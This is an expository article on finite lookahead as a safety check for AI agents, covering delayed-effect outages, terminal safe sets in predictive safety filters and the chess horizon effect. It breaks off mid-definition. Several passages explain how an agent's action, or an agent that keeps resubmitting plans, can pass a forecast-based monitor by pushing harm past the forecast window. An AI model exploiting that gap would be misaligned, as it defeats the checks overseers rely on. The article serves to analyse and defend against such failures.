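# Finite lookahead and the delayed consequences of AI agent actions

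## Agent actions that take effect later

Finite lookahead means predicting, before taking an action, what it will lead to over a limited number of steps or period of time. Chess programs choose their moves this way, and many industrial controllers use it to set valves and motors. Developers now apply it to AI agents by having a separate component forecast the consequences of a proposed action and block the action if the forecast includes harm. An action will pass this check if its harm comes later than the forecast covers. This can easily happen by accident with software, because a command run today can start something next month.

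Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other programs or sending messages to other agents. In a language-model agent, that system is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model writes a tool call, which is a short structured request such as a command to run. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next call. A session is the series of calls from the user's request until the agent stops. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median unbroken stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, but the length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within a few months.

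The *state* is everything about the world that bears on what happens next: the files on a disk, the settings of the servers, and also the list of jobs that a scheduler will start tonight. An *action* is one tool call. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action, the workings of the world, $f$, produce the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

*Lookahead* is predicting $s_{t+1}, s_{t+2}, \ldots, s_{t+N}$ before carrying out $a_t$. The number of steps predicted, $N$, is the *horizon*. For a robot arm that moves ten times a second, a horizon of $N$ steps always covers $N/10$ seconds. A software agent's steps vary in duration, so the same number of steps can cover very different lengths of time. Ten tool calls may take eight seconds, or a whole night if one of them is an instruction to wait until morning.

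A prediction also needs an assumption about what the agent does in the meantime. One possible assumption is *inaction*, which means the agent does nothing further, as if somebody had switched it off, while the world keeps changing. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for agents that work over simulated weeks, defines the state of the world as changing by its own clock "whether or not the agent is watching". The agent in this environment cannot alter the news and market prices it watches, because they are recordings. On a real server, the agent's earlier actions cause some of what happens after it stops.

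A *delayed effect* is a change that an action causes but that appears only after further steps or time have passed. Until it appears, the effect is *pending*, meaning that it is already under way but not yet visible.

### Three kinds of delay

Some actions take effect at a set time. The simplest example is a scheduled job, a program that runs unattended at fixed times. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) describe an outage that such a job caused at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Engineers wanted to automate the removal of blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. They wrote a task that would regularly query a database for blocks marked for deletion and delete them. The query left the value of one parameter empty, so the database server returned every block. The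 code was merged on 5 February and went live on 20 February at 17:46. Ten minutes later the task began to run. It withdrew about 1,100 address blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, before an engineer shut it down at 18:46.

The change had passed the engineers' tests, which followed the steps a customer would take. No test covered the task changing customers' data without a request from anyone, and the mock data the engineers used to simulate the change was not good enough to expose the bug.

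Other effects spread gradually. A configuration change may reach machines one at a time and cause trouble only on those it has reached. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) gives the timeline of a larger failure at the same company. At 11:05 engineers changed the access permissions in a database, and the change reached the database cluster gradually. Every five minutes, a query on that database produced a file for the company's bot-detection software, and an automatic process sent the file to every machine in the network. When the query ran on an updated part of the cluster, it returned duplicate rows, which pushed the file past a fixed limit of 200 entries and crashed the software that handles traffic. Customers first saw errors at 11:28.

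A check of the network ten minutes after the change would have shown no problem. Some checks made much later would also have shown no problem, because the network alternated for a while between working and failing, depending on which part of the cluster had produced the latest file. The engineers at first suspected an attack.

In the third kind of delay, the effect comes at no set time. Altered data does harm only when a person or another program relies on it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how often language models cause such damage. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields, along with pairs of instructions that cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense and then merging the files again. A model that made no mistakes would return the original document. After 20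 edits, the three best models in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average.

The rate is dated, since stronger models have come out since April 2026, but two other findings matter more here. The errors were sparse, severe and silent, in documents that a user may have neither the time nor the expertise to review, so they could easily go unnoticed until somebody used the ledger. Early scores also predicted later damage poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20.

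The reader can also be a piece of code, and one failure can combine several delays. Willison (2025) quotes Google's official report on an incident in June 2025. Starting on 29 May, Google's engineers had added new code to a system that checks usage quotas, rolling it out region by region, which is the standard precaution. The faulty lines never ran during the rollout because they needed a certain policy change to trigger them. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the database and triggered them. The policy was not rolled out region by region as the code had been, and it spread around the world within seconds.

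### A cleanup job and its four dates

Suppose that on 1 March a company asks an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent finds a folder that grows every day and schedules a nightly job to delete any file in it older than 30 days. Then it runs the job once as a test. The oldest file is 10 days old, so the test deletes nothing and produces no errors. The session ends after 40 minutes.

The job keeps running. Around 21 March, the oldest file becomes more than 30 days old and the job deletes it. Every night after that, the job deletes another day's files. The company keeps backups for 14 days, so the backups of the first deleted files expire around 4 April. On 30 June, an auditor asks for the files.

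| Moment | Date | Days after the action | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 March | 0 | The job is on the schedule and every file is in place |
| First effect | about 21 March | 20 | The oldest files leave the disk; copies remain in the backups |
| Point of no return | about 4 April | 34 | The last copies of those files lapse |
| Discovery | 30 June | 121 | The auditor asks for the files |

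Until 21 March, cancelling the job undoes everything. For the next two weeks, someone would also have to restore files from the backups. After 4 April, the first files can no longer be recovered. Each file becomes unrecoverable 44 days after it is created, so by 30 June everything from before the middle of May is lost, while files from the second half of May are still in the backups.

A careful check at the end of the session would correctly show that the files are all there, the test run was clean, the server works, and the job is scheduled as intended. It would not show the first effect, the point of no return or the discovery, because none of them has happened yet. The nearest is 20 days away, or 720 times the length of the session. A short forecast would not reach them either. A prediction of the next ten tool calls probably ends within the hour, and a prediction of the next full day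 ends on 2 March, with every file still in place.

On 1 March, the only trace of the coming loss is the entry in the schedule. Anyone who combined that entry with the age of the files and the backup period could already calculate the dates 21 March and 4 April, but nothing on the server indicates the 30 June date.

The four moments are not always separate in real incidents. The closest match to the audit is a case at JPMorgan, where employees were troubleshooting a project to delete old communications. In June 2019, according to NBC Chicago's report on an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), they ran deletion tasks on messages from early 2018. They believed that the firm's archiving vendor had protected every record the firm was legally required to keep, but the vendor had not applied the protection to one email domain. NYU's record of the order, dated 22 June 2023, puts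 the loss at about 47 million messages from some 8,700 mailboxes. The action, the first effect and the point of no return happened together, but the loss was not discovered until October 2019, when a team collecting records for legal cases noticed that emails were missing. Messages requested in at least twelve investigations no longer existed. The SEC called the effect on those investigations "unknown – and unknowable" and fined the firm $4 million.

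The Australian pension fund UniSuper had the reverse experience. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google's operators left one field blank while setting up a private cloud for the fund in early 2023. The system filled in a default that nobody involved knew about, a fixed term of one year followed by automatic deletion. When the year ended, the system deleted the cloud without warning UniSuper, because it sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested. Everybody noticed the deletion quickly, and it could still be reversed because backups outside the deleted cloud had survived. The two companies restored the service over several days.

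Like the end-of-session check, common ways of judging agents miss consequences that appear later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, reports that none of the tool-use benchmarks it examined scores whether the agent recorded a way to roll an action back. These benchmarks count an irreversible payment or deletion as correct if it satisfies the task, so the cleanup agent would get full marks.

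*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) comes closer to the problem. One of its sample requests is to delete old documents to free up space, and an agent can fail for skipping a step, such as checking that a backup exists before deleting a file. The best of 16 models met every criterion in only 48.3% of 205 scenarios. However, agents are judged when they declare the task complete or reach a limit of 50 steps. A rule about what an agent must do before deleting a file also would not apply on 1 March, because the agent only schedules the deletion that day.

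The same gap affects figures on how often agents do something irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible. Its model Claude judged each call separately, and the company notes that it could not reconstruct how single calls add up to longer sequences. Adding a line to a schedule is very easy to undo on the day it is added, so the cleanup job would most likely not have been counted as irreversible.

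An ordinary agent could do all of this. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for long-lived agents in which the agent can create, change and manage scheduled jobs, including recurring ones and its own future work sessions. Commercial products have this feature too. *Run prompts on a schedule*, part of Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, lists tools that let the agent create, list and cancel recurring tasks. These tasks expire after seven days so that a forgotten one cannot run forever. Under that rule, a cleanup job would have ended about 8 March without deleting anything. But the rule covers only Claude Code's own scheduler. A job that the agent adds to the server's scheduler with an ordinary command does not expire unless somebody sets an expiry date.

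A longer forecast catches some delayed harms but not others. A 34-day forecast would have included the loss in the cleanup case, but would have ended about eleven months before UniSuper's cloud was deleted. A short forecast made on 1 March ends with every file in place and a deletion job scheduled, so checking only that the files still exist would miss the coming loss. Control engineers, who can also compute only a short way ahead, require the prediction to end in a *terminal safe set*, a set of states from which a known fallback keeps the system safe for all later time. Judging an agent's action from a short prediction likewise requires a condition on the state where the prediction ends.

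## How a terminal safe set makes a short lookahead safe

A system can respect every safety limit now and still be certain to break one later. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a review of work that combines machine learning with control engineering, bases its account of safety on this fact.

### A car and a wall

A car drives towards a wall. Its state is its distance to the wall, $d$, and its speed, $v$. At each step the driver can raise the speed by 1, hold it or lower it by 1 (never below 0), and the distance then falls by the new speed. The car crashes if $d$ drops below 0.

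Suppose $d = 10$ and $v = 4$, and the driver wants to accelerate. A filter with a two-step horizon allows this because a second move exists that avoids a crash. Accelerating leads to $d = 5, v = 5$, and braking then leads to $d = 1, v = 4$. But from $d = 5, v = 5$, even full braking covers 4 units and then 3 more, so the crash is already unavoidable when the filter detects it at the next step.

The remedy is a condition on the last predicted state. A car that brakes from speed $v$ covers $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ before it stops, so the filter should demand that the prediction end with

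$$d \geq \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

| Driver's move | State after step 1 | State after braking in step 2 | Room needed to stop | Two-step filter without the condition | Two-step filter with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | $d=5, v=5$ | $d=1, v=4$ | 6 | Allows | Rejects |
| Hold speed | $d=6, v=4$ | $d=3, v=3$ | 3 | Allows | Allows |
| Brake | $d=7, v=3$ | $d=5, v=2$ | 1 | Allows | Allows |

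Holding speed only just passes, because braking from $d = 6, v = 4$ covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units and stops the car right at the wall.

### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed the general version of this check so that a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error, could practise on a real machine without breaking it. Their *predictive safety filter* sits between the program and the machine. It uses ideas from model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans N steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from where it ended up.

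Write $X$ for the states within the safety limits, $A$ for the actions the machine can perform, and $T$ for the terminal safe set. At time $t$ the machine is in state $s_t$ and the learning program proposes the action $a_t^{\text{prop}}$. The notation $s_{i|t}$ means the state predicted for $i$ steps after time $t$. The filter solves

$$\min_{a_{0|t},\,\dots,\,a_{N-1|t}} \; \lVert a_t^{\text{prop}} - a_{0|t} \rVert$$

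subject to

$$s_{0|t} = s_t, \qquad s_{i+1|t} = f(s_{i|t}, a_{i|t}), \qquad s_{i|t} \in X, \qquad a_{i|t} \in A \qquad (i = 0, \dots, N-1),$$

$$s_{N|t} \in T.$$

The filter searches for an N-step plan that follows the model $f$, stays within the limits at every step and ends in the terminal safe set. Among such plans, it picks one whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action. If the proposed action can itself start a safe plan, it goes through unchanged. In the car example, the filter would replace accelerating with holding speed. The filter does not take the task into account, so the later actions in its plan only need to be safe. The learning program will normally propose a better action at the next step.

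The filter then handles three cases:

1. It finds an N-step plan. It stores the plan as the backup plan and carries out the first action.
2. It finds no N-step plan, but it found one fewer than N steps ago. It solves the same problem with a horizon shortened by one step for each step since then. The unused part of the backup plan is always one solution.
3. The backup plan has run out. The machine is then in the terminal safe set, and the known fallback for that set takes over.

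An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), describes a simpler filter for linear systems. In the second case, that filter replays the stored actions, corrected for small deviations. Solving the shortened problem instead lets a filter stay closer to the actions the learning program proposes.

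### Why a safe plan never runs out

Recursive feasibility means that if a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. The proof shifts the old plan by one step.

Assume that $T$ lies within the limits and is an invariant set under some *terminal controller* $\kappa$, a fixed rule for choosing actions. So if $s$ is in $T$, then $\kappa(s)$ is an action the machine can perform and $f(s, \kappa(s))$ is in $T$ too. At time $t$ the filter finds the plan

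$$a_{0|t},\; a_{1|t},\; \dots,\; a_{N-1|t},$$

which ends in a state $s_{N|t}$ in $T$. The machine carries out $a_{0|t}$. If the model is right, it arrives exactly where the plan put it, at $s_{1|t}$. Now drop the action just taken and append the terminal controller's action:

$$a_{1|t},\; \dots,\; a_{N-1|t},\; \kappa(s_{N|t}).$$

This plan also has N steps. The old plan kept the states up to $s_{N|t}$ within the limits, and the one new state, $f(s_{N|t}, \kappa(s_{N|t}))$, is in $T$ because $T$ is invariant. So the problem at time $t+1$ has a solution. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so one safe plan at the start is enough to keep the machine safe forever.

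The car's terminal set passes this test, with braking as the terminal controller. If $d \geq v(v-1)/2$ and the car brakes, the new speed is $v-1$ and the new distance is at least $v(v-1)/2 - (v-1) = (v-1)(v-2)/2$, which is the distance needed to stop from the new speed.

The proof holds for any N. A two-step plan is as safe as a two-hundred-step plan because the terminal set ensures safety at all times after the plan ends.

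The proof shows only that a plan exists, and a solver can still fail to find it in the few milliseconds available. Storing the last plan also helps here, because the shifted plan is ready to use without any search.

### Terminal sets that the system may leave

Wabersich and Zeilinger's condition on the terminal safe set is weaker than invariance. The fallback must always respect the limits, but it may take the system out of the set along the way.

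Their test case uses such a set. A learning program has to swing a pendulum up from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without going beyond 185 degrees on one side or 60 on the other. The terminal set contains the states in which the pendulum is within 30 degrees of hanging and moving no faster than 30 degrees per second, and the fallback is to apply no torque. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still swinging outwards leaves this set at the next step, but it soon falls back. Without the filter, the program broke the limits. With the filter and a horizon of 20 steps, it learned the swing-up in eight attempts, about 30 seconds of practice, without breaking them.

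The shift argument fails for such sets because the appended action can end outside $T$, which may leave no N-step plan at all. In the car example, let $T$ contain only the states with an *even* speed and enough room to brake. From $d = 6, v = 4$, a two-step filter finds the plan "brake, brake", which passes through $d = 3, v = 3$ and ends at $d = 1, v = 2$, inside $T$. After the car brakes once, a new two-step plan from $d = 3, v = 3$ would have to end at an even speed. Braking twice ends at speed 1, and braking any less hits the wall, so no two-step plan exists, even though the car can still stop in time.

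The stored plan has one action left, which is to brake. Braking takes the car to $d = 1, v = 2$, where a two-step plan exists again. Without the stored plan, the filter would have had no action to return at $d = 3, v = 3$.

Engineers can build the terminal set from any behaviour they already know to be safe. They can then enlarge it by adding any state from which the filter has found a plan, because later plans can safely end there. In a simulation of a weight on a spring, Wabersich and Zeilinger started with a small terminal set and enlarged it this way. After 115 steps, it covered a significant part of the state space.

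### The price of a short horizon

If the terminal set is invariant, adding one action of the terminal controller turns any N-step plan into a plan of N+1 steps. So a longer horizon never removes a safe option, and it may add some. A shorter horizon can therefore make the filter stricter but not unsafe.

How much stricter depends on the terminal set. The set $d \geq v(v-1)/2$ already contains every state from which the car can stop, so a one-step filter allows exactly the same moves as a hundred-step filter. Engineers rarely know the whole safe set. Suppose they know only that a car standing still is safe, and require every plan to end at speed 0. At $d = 10, v = 4$:

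- With a horizon of 5, the filter lets the driver hold speed or brake, as before.
- With a horizon of 4, it only lets the driver brake, because holding speed would leave three steps in which to stop from speed 4.
- With a horizon of 3, it finds no plan. But a car that set off from rest under this filter would never be in this state, because the filter would never let it go faster than 2.

That speed limit applies even on an empty road with the wall miles away. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in robots. States of rest can nearly always serve as the terminal set, but the robot then moves slowly because it must be able to stop by the end of every plan. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, recommends a large terminal set because a small one limits the states from which the controller can start.

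Experiments suggest that the terminal condition can matter more than a few extra steps of horizon. In *Safe Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, La Rocca, Lunardi and colleagues simulated a double pendulum whose target they placed close to its joint limits. A controller with a horizon of 32 steps and no terminal condition broke a limit in 68 of 100 runs. A controller with a horizon of 28 steps, an approximate terminal set and a procedure for stopping safely when planning failed broke a limit in 9. The stopping procedure accounts for part of the difference, since it ended 28 of the runs early.

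### Safety without an invariant terminal set

A long enough horizon also gives recursive feasibility, without a terminal set. In the car example, if the top speed is $V$, a horizon of $V$ steps is enough, because a braking car travels no farther after that. A three-step filter would have caught the mistake at $d = 10, v = 4$. But at $d = 36, v = 9$, it would let the driver accelerate to $d = 26, v = 10$, from which the car needs 45 units to stop.

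For most machines, nobody has such a formula. Lunardi and colleagues note that the necessary length is generally unknown and that, even if engineers knew it, the computation might take too long. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes the horizons that one general result requires as "typically very large".

Their own method drops the terminal constraint and multiplies the cost of the last part of the plan by a large weight. The cost measures how far the system is from a resting state. They prove that if the best plan does not reach a certain region around the resting state by step N, it never visited that region earlier either, so its cost must have been high at every step. If the best plan's cost is low enough, the plan must therefore end in the region, even though the terminal set is used only in the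 proof and not as a constraint. The method relies on a cost that drives the system towards rest. A safety filter's cost measures only the distance from the proposed action, which may drive the system anywhere, so the result does not directly apply to safety filters.

Another approach keeps the terminal set but places weaker requirements on it. This matters because engineers usually have to approximate the set, often with a neural network, and even an approximation that contains only safe states may not be invariant. For example, every state in the car's even-speed set is safe, but from $d = 6, v = 4$ the car cannot stay in the set for the next step.

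It can, however, always be back in two steps. Let $B_K(T)$ be the set of states from which the system can reach $T$ in exactly $K$ steps without breaking a limit. Lunardi and colleagues define, among others, these classes:

| Class | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Control invariant | $T \subseteq B_1(T)$ | From every state in $T$, some action keeps the system in $T$ |
| K-step invariant | $T \subseteq B_K(T)$ | From every state in $T$, the system can be in $T$ again after exactly $K$ steps |
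| Up-to-N-step invariant | $T \subseteq B_K(T)$ for some $K \leq N$ | One return time of at most N steps works for all states |
| Within-N-step invariant | $T \subseteq B_1(T) \cup \dots \cup B_N(T)$ | Every state has a return time of at most N steps, but the times may differ |

The even-speed set is two-step invariant. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) uses such sets by moving the constraint. If the last plan had its tenth state in $T$, the next plan must have its ninth state in $T$, the one after that its eighth, and so on. The controller also penalizes plans whose final state is outside $T$. When a state later than the constrained one lands in $T$, the constraint moves to that state, then resumes moving one step earlier with each new plan.

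The 2026 paper corrects the 2023 paper's claimed proof that within-N-step invariance makes this scheme recursively feasible. The proof assumed that the state held in $T$ stays the same while the countdown runs, but the controller replans at every step and can swap that state for another with a different return time. The moment when the final state could be back in $T$ may therefore never come. Up-to-N-step invariance avoids this problem. If all states share a return time $K$, the final state can be in $T$ when the countdown reaches $N-K$, whichever state the controller has chosen.

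In the 2023 simulations of a three-joint robot arm, all controllers had a horizon of 35 steps and each made 100 runs. With a safety margin of 2% on the learned set, the results were:

| Controller | Completed | Stopped safely | Broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal condition | 69 | – | 31 |
| Penalty for ending outside the set | 69 | – | 31 |
| Same penalty, with safe stopping | 70 | 11 | 19 |
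| Strict terminal constraint, with safe stopping | 70 | 8 | 22 |
| Moving constraint, with safe stopping | 77 | 18 | 5 |

The penalty alone did not change the number of failures. A controller that is only penalized for ending in an unsafe state will still do so when the task objective outweighs the penalty. The strict constraint still failed in 22 runs because the safe set was only approximate. Adding a 10% margin reduced its failures to 9 and the moving constraint's failures to 3.

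Safe stopping requires the weakest condition: from every state in $T$, the robot can come to rest within a known number of steps. $T$ does not need to be invariant in any sense. When planning fails, the robot follows its last good plan while a second processor works out how to stop from the state where that plan ends. This is similar to the stored backup plan, except that the controller computes the fallback only when planning fails.

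Lunardi and colleagues argue that an approximate set is more likely to meet these weaker conditions than to be invariant. The weaker conditions are no easier to verify exactly than invariance.

### When the model is wrong

The shift argument relies on the machine arriving exactly where the plan predicted. Suppose the car can travel up to half a unit further than predicted in each step that it moves. Braking from $v = 4$ could then take 7.5 units, so the car at $d = 6$, which previously had just enough room to stop, could hit the wall. A safe terminal condition for a moving car becomes $d \geq (v^2-1)/2$. At $d = 10, v = 4$, the filter must now make the driver brake at once, because holding speed for one more step could leave the car at $d = 5.5$ when it needs 7.5 units to stop.

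Wabersich and Zeilinger generalise this idea. They compute the backup plan with the best available model and surround it with a tube, a band of states that contains the true path with a chosen probability. The tube widens with every predicted step, as errors build up. To keep all of it within the limits, the filter applies stricter limits to the plan. It reduces the limits on the state $i$ steps ahead by the fraction

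$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\, \frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the reduction after one step and $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the controller can correct a deviation. A small $\rho$ means fast corrections, so the tube soon stops growing. The pendulum experiment used $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, which tightens the limits on the twentieth predicted state by about 38%. An uncertain model thus makes long horizons costly, because each additional step must fit within narrower limits.

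If the model error is small enough, the filter keeps the system safe for all time with the chosen probability. The error bound must hold at every future step, including in situations the data did not cover, so the filter also keeps its plans out of regions where the model is too uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) extends this to neural network models. Its proof of feasibility requires the last predicted states to lie in a robust terminal set and the model's uncertainty there to stay below a limit.

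Robots in unfamiliar surroundings face a further difficulty, because a set that is safe in one room may contain an obstacle in the next. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that the remaining challenge is to construct a valid terminal set while the robot is running. It also notes that any filter's guarantee is only as good as the model, the uncertainty assumptions and the safe set it relies on.

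### Recovery when no plan exists

A gust of wind or a bad starting position can put a machine in a state from which no safe plan exists, so the basic filter has no solution. A common fix is to soften the limits, letting the plan break them but keeping the total violation as small as possible. The problem then always has a solution, but the machine isn't guaranteed to get back to safety. If the controller shifts the old plan by one step, the new plan may contain just as much violation.

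In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) solve this with a margin that grows along the plan. A state $i$ steps ahead must stay inside the limits by a margin $\Delta_i$, with $\Delta_0 = 0 < \Delta_1 < \Delta_2$ and so on. If a state five steps ahead violates its tightened limit, then one step later it is four steps ahead and subject to the smaller margin $\Delta_4$, so its violation shrinks. Shifting the plan therefore reduces the total violation.

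The last state needs separate treatment because the plan may not reach the terminal set. The method handles it with a *control barrier function*, a measure of danger that is zero or negative in the safe set. Outside that set, at least within a certain region, some available action can always reduce it. The method then adds the violations along the plan to a heavily weighted penalty for the last state. The researchers prove that the smallest achievable total is itself a control barrier function, and that it works over a region at least as large as the original's. At each step the controller computes this minimum, then picks the plan closest to the proposed action from those that achieve it. If no further disturbance occurs, the violations shrink towards zero.

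In one simulation, a car travelling at about 5 metres per second had to stay within 2 metres of the centre of its lane. The researchers started it from the most extreme positions and headings for which their theory guaranteed recovery. With a horizon of 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, the car returned to the safe set every time.

This kind of recovery only helps when a system can cross a limit and come back. The car at $d = 5, v = 5$ will hit the wall whatever the method computes. Similarly, a company that has deleted its last copy of a file cannot get it back.

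### The field in 2026

The review by Schoellig and colleagues compares three ways to build a safety filter. *Reachability analysis* computes in advance the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe. The filter then runs quickly, but the advance computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. According to Wabersich and Zeilinger, such methods are practical only up to three or four variables unless they are allowed to be overly cautious. Neural networks can approximate the set for larger systems, but Lunardi and colleagues point out that this loses the formal guarantee. A hand-built control barrier function takes less computation than a full reachability analysis, but it usually covers only part of the safe set and is hard to find for nonlinear systems.

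The predictive safety filter needs only a small terminal set. It shows that a state is safe by finding a path from that state into the terminal set, so it never computes the large safe set. Most of the computation therefore happens while the machine is running. For linear systems with simple limits, each step means solving a standard problem, which computers can do quickly. For nonlinear systems the problem is much harder, and the solver may miss a solution that exists.

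A related method, *model predictive shielding*, avoids the search. It fixes one backup rule in advance, such as "brake fully", and simulates what would happen if that rule took over right after the proposed action. If the simulation reaches the terminal set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup rule takes over for that step. This method requires only a simulator and a backup rule. However, according to Lunardi and colleagues, the simulation may have to run for a long time, and a program unaware of the safety limits may trigger the backup rule so often that little of the task gets done.

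The open problems listed in the review include keeping these guarantees while a deployed system continues to learn. They also include extending the methods to distributed systems and to *time-varying* systems, where the same action in the same situation can have different results at different times.

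## What a fixed horizon misses

A lookahead of $N$ steps with no condition on its last state can fail in three ways. An *omission* happens when the harm comes more than $N$ steps after the action, so the forecast doesn't include it. *Displacement* happens when a planner counts only the harm inside its forecast and therefore prefers actions that delay the harm until after the forecast ends. A *late warning* happens when the harm enters the forecast too late to prevent, as with the car that accelerated towards the wall.

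### Harm that comes after the forecast ends

The cleanup job of 1 March is an omission for any forecast shorter than 20 days. Looking further ahead reduces this problem but does not remove it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove how large the loss can be. They consider an agent that acts for $H$ steps, looks $k$ steps ahead each time and counts everything later as zero. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty that a single step can bring, there are environments in which the agent falls short of the best possible total by at least

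$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor.$$

In a task of 100 steps, an agent that looks 9 steps ahead can lose reward equal to nine times $R_{\max}$, and one that looks 19 steps ahead can lose four times $R_{\max}$. These losses occur in the worst case, when the decisive rewards lie just past the lookahead.

Their experiments show how much one early step can matter. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to answer questions by moving from fact to fact through a database. The researchers set traps, moves that scored well immediately but led to poor results later. When the agent chose each move by its immediate score, it often fell into a trap on the first move. A short lookahead made this much rarer. But when the researchers forced the agent into a trap on its first move, every method failed, including lookahead.

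### Harm that a planner pushes away

Displacement is best known from computer chess. According to *Giraffe* (2015), a paper about a chess program, an average position has about 35 possible moves and an average game lasts about 80 plies (a ply is one move by one player). Programs can't search every possible game, so they search to a fixed depth and score the positions they reach with a *static evaluation*, which mainly counts the pieces on the board without searching further moves. Berliner's *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) named the resulting errors the *horizon effect*.

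His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), contains the standard example, and Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, gives the moves in modern notation. A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but another black pawn then advances to c4 and traps it there. White will lose the bishop whatever happens. The program playing White searches three plies and then plays out any captures before it counts the pieces. It compares two lines:

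1. White retreats at once with Bb3, Black plays c4, and White makes any third move. The next capture takes the bishop, so the program counts a lost bishop.
2. White first advances a pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. Black captures the pawn, and White retreats with Bb3. The three plies are now used up and no black piece can capture the bishop, so the program counts only a lost pawn.

The program chooses the pawn move. Black can still play c4 one ply later, so White loses the bishop as well as the pawn. On the next turn the program would probably give up a rook for a bishop, because this again delays c4 until after the search ends. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. In an endgame Friedel describes, Black could win easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the time instead sacrificed four pawns in a row to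 keep the rook, which left the game a draw.

A software agent has the same incentive. Suppose a planner subtracts one point from an option's score for each needed file that the company will lose in the next seven days. Deleting 50 such files today scores −50. Scheduling the nightly cleanup job scores 0, so the planner chooses it, although from 21 March the job will delete a day's files every night.

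A filter that only accepts or rejects plans can also displace harm beyond the forecast period, if the agent keeps proposing plans until one passes. Suppose 100 plans would all destroy needed files, 95 of them within that period. The filter rejects those 95, so any plan that passes is one of the five that would destroy the files later.

One early fix for chess programs was to follow each new best line for two more plies. In the bishop example, that is enough to find c4. But the program would still miss a threat that takes two moves to carry out, and Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" could not solve the problem.

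### What makes a position quiet

The usual remedy is *quiescence search*, which continues past the fixed depth until it reaches a *quiet* position, one that a static evaluation can score reliably. The idea dates back to the start of computer chess. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) quotes a warning by Claude Shannon, who wrote the first serious paper on the subject in 1950, that a simple evaluation applies only in "relatively quiescent positions".

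A program usually tests whether any capture would change the score by trying the captures, then the recaptures, and so on until none is worth making. Each capture removes a piece from the board, so a search limited to captures must end.

The program in the bishop example did this and still went wrong. It treated the position after the retreat to b3 as quiet because Black's move to c4 captures nothing. Programmers can include other kinds of move, such as attacks on trapped pieces, but each addition makes the search larger. *Giraffe* warns that weaker forms of the horizon effect remain if the search includes too few kinds of move. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, says that programmers must experiment a lot to get quiescence search to work.

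Quietness is therefore a heuristic. It means only that none of the changes the programmer thought to check for is about to happen, which is much weaker than being in a terminal safe set.

A server can look quiet in the same misleading way. On the evening of 1 March, a check for current activity would show none, even though the deletion job is already scheduled.

Berliner suggested two better approaches. One is to apply the same rules in the quiescence search as in the main search. The other is to keep a description of every threat found during the search and check, before scoring a position, whether each one has really gone away. The second approach would have worked for the bishop, because the program had already found c4 when it considered retreating immediately. For a software agent, the equivalent would be a list of the effects it has set in motion.

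### How much warning a repair needs

In robotics, the extreme case of a late warning is an *inevitable collision state*, a state from which the robot will eventually collide whatever it does. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) shows that the time needed to avoid such a state depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. A robot moving at speed $v$ with maximum braking $a$ needs $v/a$ seconds to stop in front of a wall. If an object is coming towards it at speed $v_b$, the robot must also reverse until it is moving away equally fast, which takes $(v+v_b)/a$ seconds in total. At 10 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2 seconds for the wall and 4 seconds for an object approaching at the robot's own speed.

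Let the *repair time* $L$ be the time from the first warning until someone or something has prevented the harm, including any time a person needs to read an alert and respond.

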